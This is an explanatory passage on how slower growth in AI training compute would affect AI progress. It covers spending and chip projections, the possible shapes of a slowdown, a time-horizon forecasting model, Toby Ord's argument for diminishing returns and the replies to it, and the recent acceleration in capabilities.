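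Nesov nevertheless arrived at nearly the same rate as the commenter by assuming that spending would rise slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the big technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If spending on the largest AI projects grows at a similar pace after the late 2020s, it will rise about 1.1x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4x for price-performance gives compute growth of about 1.54x a year. The agreement gives this estimate some support, but both sides chose rough inputs during the same discussion. The $80 billion figure is also out of date, since the largest cloud companies together expect to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026.

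Growth could fall below even 1.4x. Another commenter pointed out that chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so price-performance might nearly stop improving if sales stopped growing. Nesov accepted that this would make the slowdown worse, but noted that price-performance has kept improving for decades even as the reasons for it changed. Slower progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile, which would slightly offset the slowdown. Extending runs from 3.5 months, Nesov's assumption for past runs, to a year would give a one-time 3.4x increase in compute.

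### What could cause a sharp stop

Companies keep the chips they have bought, so their total computing power doesn't necessarily fall when they spend less. The table shows how fast the total would grow if a dollar kept buying 1.49 times as much computing power each year and no chips were retired. It starts from the projected total of 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 33 million of them sold that year.

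| Yearly spending on AI chips from 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Growth in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| Halves and stays there | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Falls by 90% and stays there | 1.1x | 1.1x | 1.2x |

The total would still almost double in the first year after spending stopped growing. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" even if frontier compute slows down around 2029. In a severe crash, though, the total would grow less than the table shows, because chips wear out and chipmakers would cut their research.

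A funding collapse could still reduce the size of training runs by changing who controls the chips and how they are used. A company short of cash would use its chips to serve paying customers before starting a record run. For the largest run to stop growing, spending on it would have to fall by about a third each year to cancel out a 49% annual gain in price-performance. Nesov thinks a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would bankrupt many AI companies and AI cloud providers, and expects a bust in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base. The average growth of 1.54x a year would then include several years of decline. This is the most plausible way for gradual forces to produce an abrupt fall, particularly where companies have borrowed against expected revenue.

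If a war or natural disaster closed TSMC's factories, companies would keep their existing chips but could not add more. Training runs could still set new compute records for a while, since the largest ones use only about a tenth of one developer's capacity. Growth would end once companies had moved to training all the chips they could spare from experiments and serving customers. The longer the factories stayed closed, the more old chips would fail without being replaced.

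Of these events, only a binding agreement to limit training runs could stop growth at once while chips and money were still plentiful. Computing capacity could keep growing in the meantime, so if the agreement ended, companies might be able to far exceed the previous record for training compute within a single training cycle.

### What could restore faster growth

Growth could also speed up again if AI earned enough money. Nesov roughly estimates that a moderately useful product sold worldwide brings in about $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies' products do. Systems that could do a substantial part of human work could earn some of the money now paid in wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so one company is already close to the lower figure. But revenue on that scale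 supports clusters costing about $100 billion, not the $770 billion that Nesov's trend would require in 2030.

You reaches a similar conclusion from the supply side. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, total investment would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing 4x a year, which You considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

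More money would not help much if factories and power plants still took years to build, so automation would have to shorten construction too. Edelman and Ho mention robots on building sites and AI systems that improve project designs, but call both very speculative. Governments and companies could save time in more ordinary ways, such as applying for permits before the funding is in place or paying for several stages at once. Edelman and Ho doubt that all this would prevent a slowdown, but their estimate of its size is rough enough that half the extra delay per tenfold increase would still be consistent with it.

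### Why the shapes look alike at first

A future slowdown could be a single step down or a gradual decline, the same two possibilities as for the years after 2018. It could also follow an S-curve, in which growth slows as compute approaches a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

*g*^(1 − *C* ÷ *K*)

where *C* is the current compute, *K* is the ceiling and *g* is the growth rate far below it. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth of 5x a year has slowed only to 4.3x, which would be hard to notice. At half the ceiling it is 2.2x.

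The table shows three such curves, each starting from a run of size 1. The step-down grows 3x every year. The gradual decline grows 3.3x in the first year, and the rate then falls by 15% a year. The S-curve has *g* = 3.4 and a ceiling of 50.

| Years from now | Single step down | Gradual decline | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 81 | 45 | 37 |
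| 5 | 243 | 77 | 45 |

After three years, the curves differ by a factor of only 1.2, while even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates for individual models can be off by a factor of 3. After five years, the step-down is more than five times as high as the S-curve, but the gradual decline and the S-curve are still within a factor of two of each other. Outsiders would need a few more years to tell whether there was a ceiling.

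A pause can look like any of the three. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Three sites should then raise the record to 2 million H100-equivalents in October, 3.5 million in November and 3.7 million in January 2028. The record would have barely moved for almost a year by September 2027, but by January it would be two and a half times as high. Epoch AI regards this jump as a return to the trend, although its estimate of that trend is uncertain. When it varied the data within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

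Data on inputs would distinguish between the possible shapes of the slowdown sooner than more estimates of the compute used to train finished models. If growth has stepped down once, spending and chip sales should keep growing at a steady rate while a single factor, such as run length, stays flat. If the lead-time model is right, each new record-size site should take longer to plan and build than the last. If growth follows an S-curve, the largest run should use a growing share of its developer's chips, then stop growing as that share approaches its limit.

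Outsiders can already follow some of these inputs. They can see construction about two years ahead. Epoch AI's data covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, but it believes the data include most of the record-holding sites. The largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster, though, because a company can divide one site between several uses or link several sites for one run. Only the developers can supply the number of chips in each run, its length and the precision of its arithmetic.

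## What would slower compute growth mean for AI progress?

Developers can improve AI systems by using compute for larger training runs or for experiments that lead to algorithmic progress. If compute grew more slowly, both uses would yield less improvement per year. The effect on AI progress would depend on whether other inputs, such as more researchers or longer computation when people use a model, could make up for the loss.

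### Why progress might slow in proportion

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, METR's measure of what AI agents can do. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Its time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3x a year.

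The model starts from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

*C* is training compute, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and *A* is the efficiency of the training methods. *F* can be any smooth function. In the second equation, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, but every improvement makes the next one harder to find. The exponents λ and β set how strong these two effects are.

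If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at the pace where extra experiments just make up for the rising difficulty:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor. The time horizon responds to training compute and better methods alike:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. If a company splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow as fast as the total:

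growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. Combining them gives an exponent of 0.89, so if research compute grew 3.5x a year, time horizons would grow about 3.0x a year.

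They tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same methods. If it is, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on a chart with two logarithmic axes, at the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of parameters and data. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

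The most debatable assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. It rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers contribute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But researchers can partly replace compute in that version, so by the same numbers, halving compute growth from 3.5x a year would not slow horizon growth if the effective number of researchers, human and AI, grew almost sixfold a year.

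### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies.

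The delay is longer for 80% because that milestone is harder, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose compute growth falls from 3.5x to 1.5x a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress is then about a third as fast, so what would have taken one year at the old rate takes 3.1 years. A milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began arrives about two years late, and one that was 3.3 years away arrives about seven years late.

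The delays would be longer if training compute has diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the larger Llama and Qwen models. In one projection that assumes this, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

#### OpenAI's newer projections

The spending figures came from The Information's September 2025 article "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem". OpenAI has since raised its planned spending several times. In February 2026, it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030 (The Business Times, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*). By July, the figure had risen to around $750 billion (Mint, *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*). Stan (2026) reported that a presentation from the same month gives $856 billion (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's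 deck says $856bn*).

The table shows the steady growth rate that each total implies, assuming OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 (its president's figure) and price-performance improves 1.49x a year.

| Projected total, 2026–2030 | Growth in spending | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45x a year | 2.2x a year |
| $750 billion | 1.57x a year | 2.3x a year |
| $856 billion | 1.65x a year | 2.5x a year |

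Even the highest projection implies a marked slowdown, since OpenAI's compute spending now grows about 3x a year. The increases raise the level of spending but have little effect on its growth rate.

These totals include the cost of serving users, while the model counts only research compute. The only yearly figures for research come from a press report quoted in an Instapundit blog post, *HEY, BIG SPENDER*. They are just over $25 billion in 2026, $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less than $100 billion in 2030 (the post prints "million", evidently by mistake). With a plausible figure for 2027, they add up to around $430 billion. The Decoder reports a similar total for training, nearly $440 billion, from OpenAI's internal documents, so the yearly figures are probably genuine. Research spending would grow 2.2x a year until 2028 and then flatten, much as in the forecast.

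If the $350 billion and the $856 billion cover the same years and kinds of spending, the higher figure would give OpenAI about 2.4 times as much compute as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Compute growing 1.5x a year would take 2.2 years to increase that much, so the seven-year delay would shrink to about five.

### Ord's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI scaling, reaches a similar conclusion from the returns to compute. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from the published scaling laws, in which error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so halving it takes 20 doublings of compute. A millionfold increase takes 8.6 years if compute grows 5x a year and 34 years if it grows 1.5x a year.

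Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, that algorithmic progress helps less than one might hope. A year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third, but each further improvement in quality still takes exponentially more compute than the last.

The returns to compute look much better when measured by the length of tasks a model can complete. With γ at 0.45, 4.6 times as much training compute doubles this time horizon. A small fall in a model's average prediction error can evidently make it much more useful, so the scaling laws alone don't show how much a slowdown in compute growth would hold back AI progress.

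Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) examined reinforcement learning (RL) using two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. The charts showed how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with more RL during training and with more inference compute, the computation a model performs while answering. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. The training curve for o3, o1's successor, was similar, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

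Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, the traditional step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

The first increases in RL added little to total training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by almost ten.

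In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Effective Altruism Forum, February 2026), Ord thought that adding chips would help AI progress about half as much as it had since 2020, and expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected companies to keep scaling and to balance their compute between pre-training, RL and inference, perhaps in the ratio 3:1:2. He also thought some new way of using compute might take over when the present ones run out.

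### How strong are the objections to Ord?

Epoch AI replied later that month that Ord's figure for RL rests on little data. The o1 charts contain only a few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also cites an experiment, at much smaller scale, in which one RL algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. If better methods doubled the slope for frontier models, Ord's millionfold increase in RL compute would become a thousandfold one, which is still ten times the increase in pre-training compute that it would replace.

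The reply also disputes that inference costs are a lasting burden. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million tokens to reach that score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls 5x to 10x a year, though it warns that smaller, cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that prices for a given performance had fallen fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models. Falling prices therefore make today's capabilities cheap later without making new records cheap to set.

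Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. Agents now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. If a task takes a person twice as long and costs an agent twice as much, the agent's cost relative to the person's is unchanged, and progress of this kind can continue. Rising costs are a problem only if they grow as a share of what a person would charge. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from longer tasks at a similar share, but it illustrates the argument with invented data, which can't settle the question.

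### Faster progress without faster training runs

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, although the record for training compute has grown no faster than before. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress showed no sign of slowing in early 2026, as the best score rose from 155 in December to 162 in June, or about 15 points a year.

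The same pattern appears in individual models. GPT-4.5 scored 138, about 11 points more than GPT-4 had two years earlier, and used perhaps ten times the training compute. GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 only five months later, probably with less compute. DeepSeek's R1 scored almost 7 points more than its base model, V3, a gain that takes non-reasoning models about a year.

Time horizons have also grown faster. METR (2026) estimates that they have doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024, or growth of 3.6x and 17x a year. The size of the change depends on the dates and method used. Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

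This is hard to reconcile with the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate. Slower growth in the largest training runs doesn't contradict the model, because it counts all research compute, which kept growing quickly. But research compute would have had to grow more than 17x a year to explain METR's recent trend, and nothing suggests it did. The model clearly leaves out something important about 2024 and 2025, though it may still hold over longer periods, since METR's full series fits the old trend almost as well as before.

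The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, time horizons and a mathematics index. Separate linear trends for reasoning models and other models fitted these three best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. The paper found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers.

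### What could explain the acceleration?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best-supported explanation for the acceleration. It fits the timing, the kinds of task that improved most, and the gap between V3 and R1. It also fits Ord's account, in which companies increased RL compute enormously while it was still a small share of total compute. If so, much of the acceleration is temporary, because RL compute can't keep growing faster than total compute once it makes up a large share of the total.

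Even a temporary acceleration could offset years of delay from slower compute growth. If time horizons doubled every 89 days for two years and then returned to the old pace, they would be about 22 times as long as the old trend implied, or 2.4 years ahead of it. In the earlier example, a milestone that was 3.3 years away when compute growth slowed arrived seven years late. With a 2.4-year lead, only 0.9 years of progress at the old pace would remain. That would take 2.8 years at the slower pace, so the milestone would arrive slightly before its original date. The seven-year delay therefore depends heavily on whether the recent gains last.

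Using more compute to run models probably contributed too. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and Ord notes that METR's measure doesn't penalise expensive agents, so time horizons could keep rising even as the cost of reaching them climbed. But running models this way leaves fewer chips for training and experiments.

It is hard to say how much of the acceleration was due to algorithmic progress in general. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons and compute estimates to calculate that better methods had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3.5 each year (95% interval of about 2 to 37). Their figure includes advances in post-training, so it doesn't separate RL from other improvements.

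AI systems may also have begun to speed up AI research, which would weaken the link between compute and progress from now on. This probably doesn't explain the change in 2024, when models were much less capable. Even the latest models cannot replace researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Partial automation can still save researchers time, but how much that speeds up progress depends on whether they are limited by ideas and working hours or by the chips they need to test ideas.

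### How soon would a slowdown show?

Progress could stay fast for some time after compute growth slows, partly because methods improve with a lag. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on the amount of experimental compute, which keeps rising even when its growth rate falls. They estimate that half of the adjustment takes months when compute is growing quickly, and slightly longer in a slowdown.

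The lag can be calculated from their second equation. If λ and β are both set to 1 for simplicity, and the growth of experimental compute drops suddenly from 3.5x to 1.5x a year, then after one year the efficiency of training methods would still be improving 2.1x a year. That rate would fall to 1.8x after two years and 1.7x after three. Most of the fall would therefore come in the first year, but the rest would take several more years.

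Their forecast leaves out the last part of the lead time, between getting compute and deploying a model trained on it. Users would therefore notice the effect of a missing data centre many months after its planned opening.

Companies can also draw on improvements they have not yet fully used, which is why Ord expected little slowing in 2026. He thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and roughly tenfold again because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford runs ten times larger than usual. He also noted that many new chips were about to come into use. These reserves could hide the effects of slower compute growth for a year or two, and progress might then slow more abruptly when they ran out. Steady capability gains in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against Ord's forecast, which concerns 2027 and later.

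### Development with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis on LessWrong considers a more extreme case, in which a company's research compute falls to a tenth of its current level and stays there. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The analysis compares this company with one that has the same starting AI capabilities but keeps its compute frozen at the current level. It estimates that the company with less compute would take about six times as long to reach the next milestone (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times).

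The slowdown is less than tenfold because the analysis defines capability as if AI development were one continuous training run, in which each new operation counts for more if the methods have improved. After the cut, the company keeps its best model and everything it has learned. Progress at first drops to a tenth of its former pace, then partly recovers as better methods make the remaining compute more effective.

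Suppose the cut reduces research effort by a factor *m*, and progress ends up *N* times slower. To reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the smaller company needs methods 10 ÷ *N* times as efficient as the other company's. Because better methods are harder to improve further, its research slows by an additional factor of (10 ÷ *N*)^β. Setting the total slowdown equal to *N* gives:

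N = (m × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

If research effort falls fourfold and β is 1, the slowdown is 6.3x. If improvements barely get harder to find (β near 0), only the loss of research effort matters and the slowdown is 4x. If they quickly get much harder to find (a very large β), the slowdown approaches the full 10x.

The sixfold estimate comes from simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which projects how AI systems might automate AI research. The median falls to about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI systems can automate coding. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms are currently improving. Another important input, the effect of experimental compute on research, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The analysis may understate the slowdown, since a company that had to start a new model from scratch would lose more than one that could keep improving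 an old one.

Both cases are much harsher than a lower growth rate, because compute never grows again. If a company lost nine tenths of its research compute but then resumed growth of 3.5x a year, it would regain its old level in 1.8 years. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress would eventually run about 1.8 years behind the original path, whereas a permanently lower growth rate would widen the gap every year.
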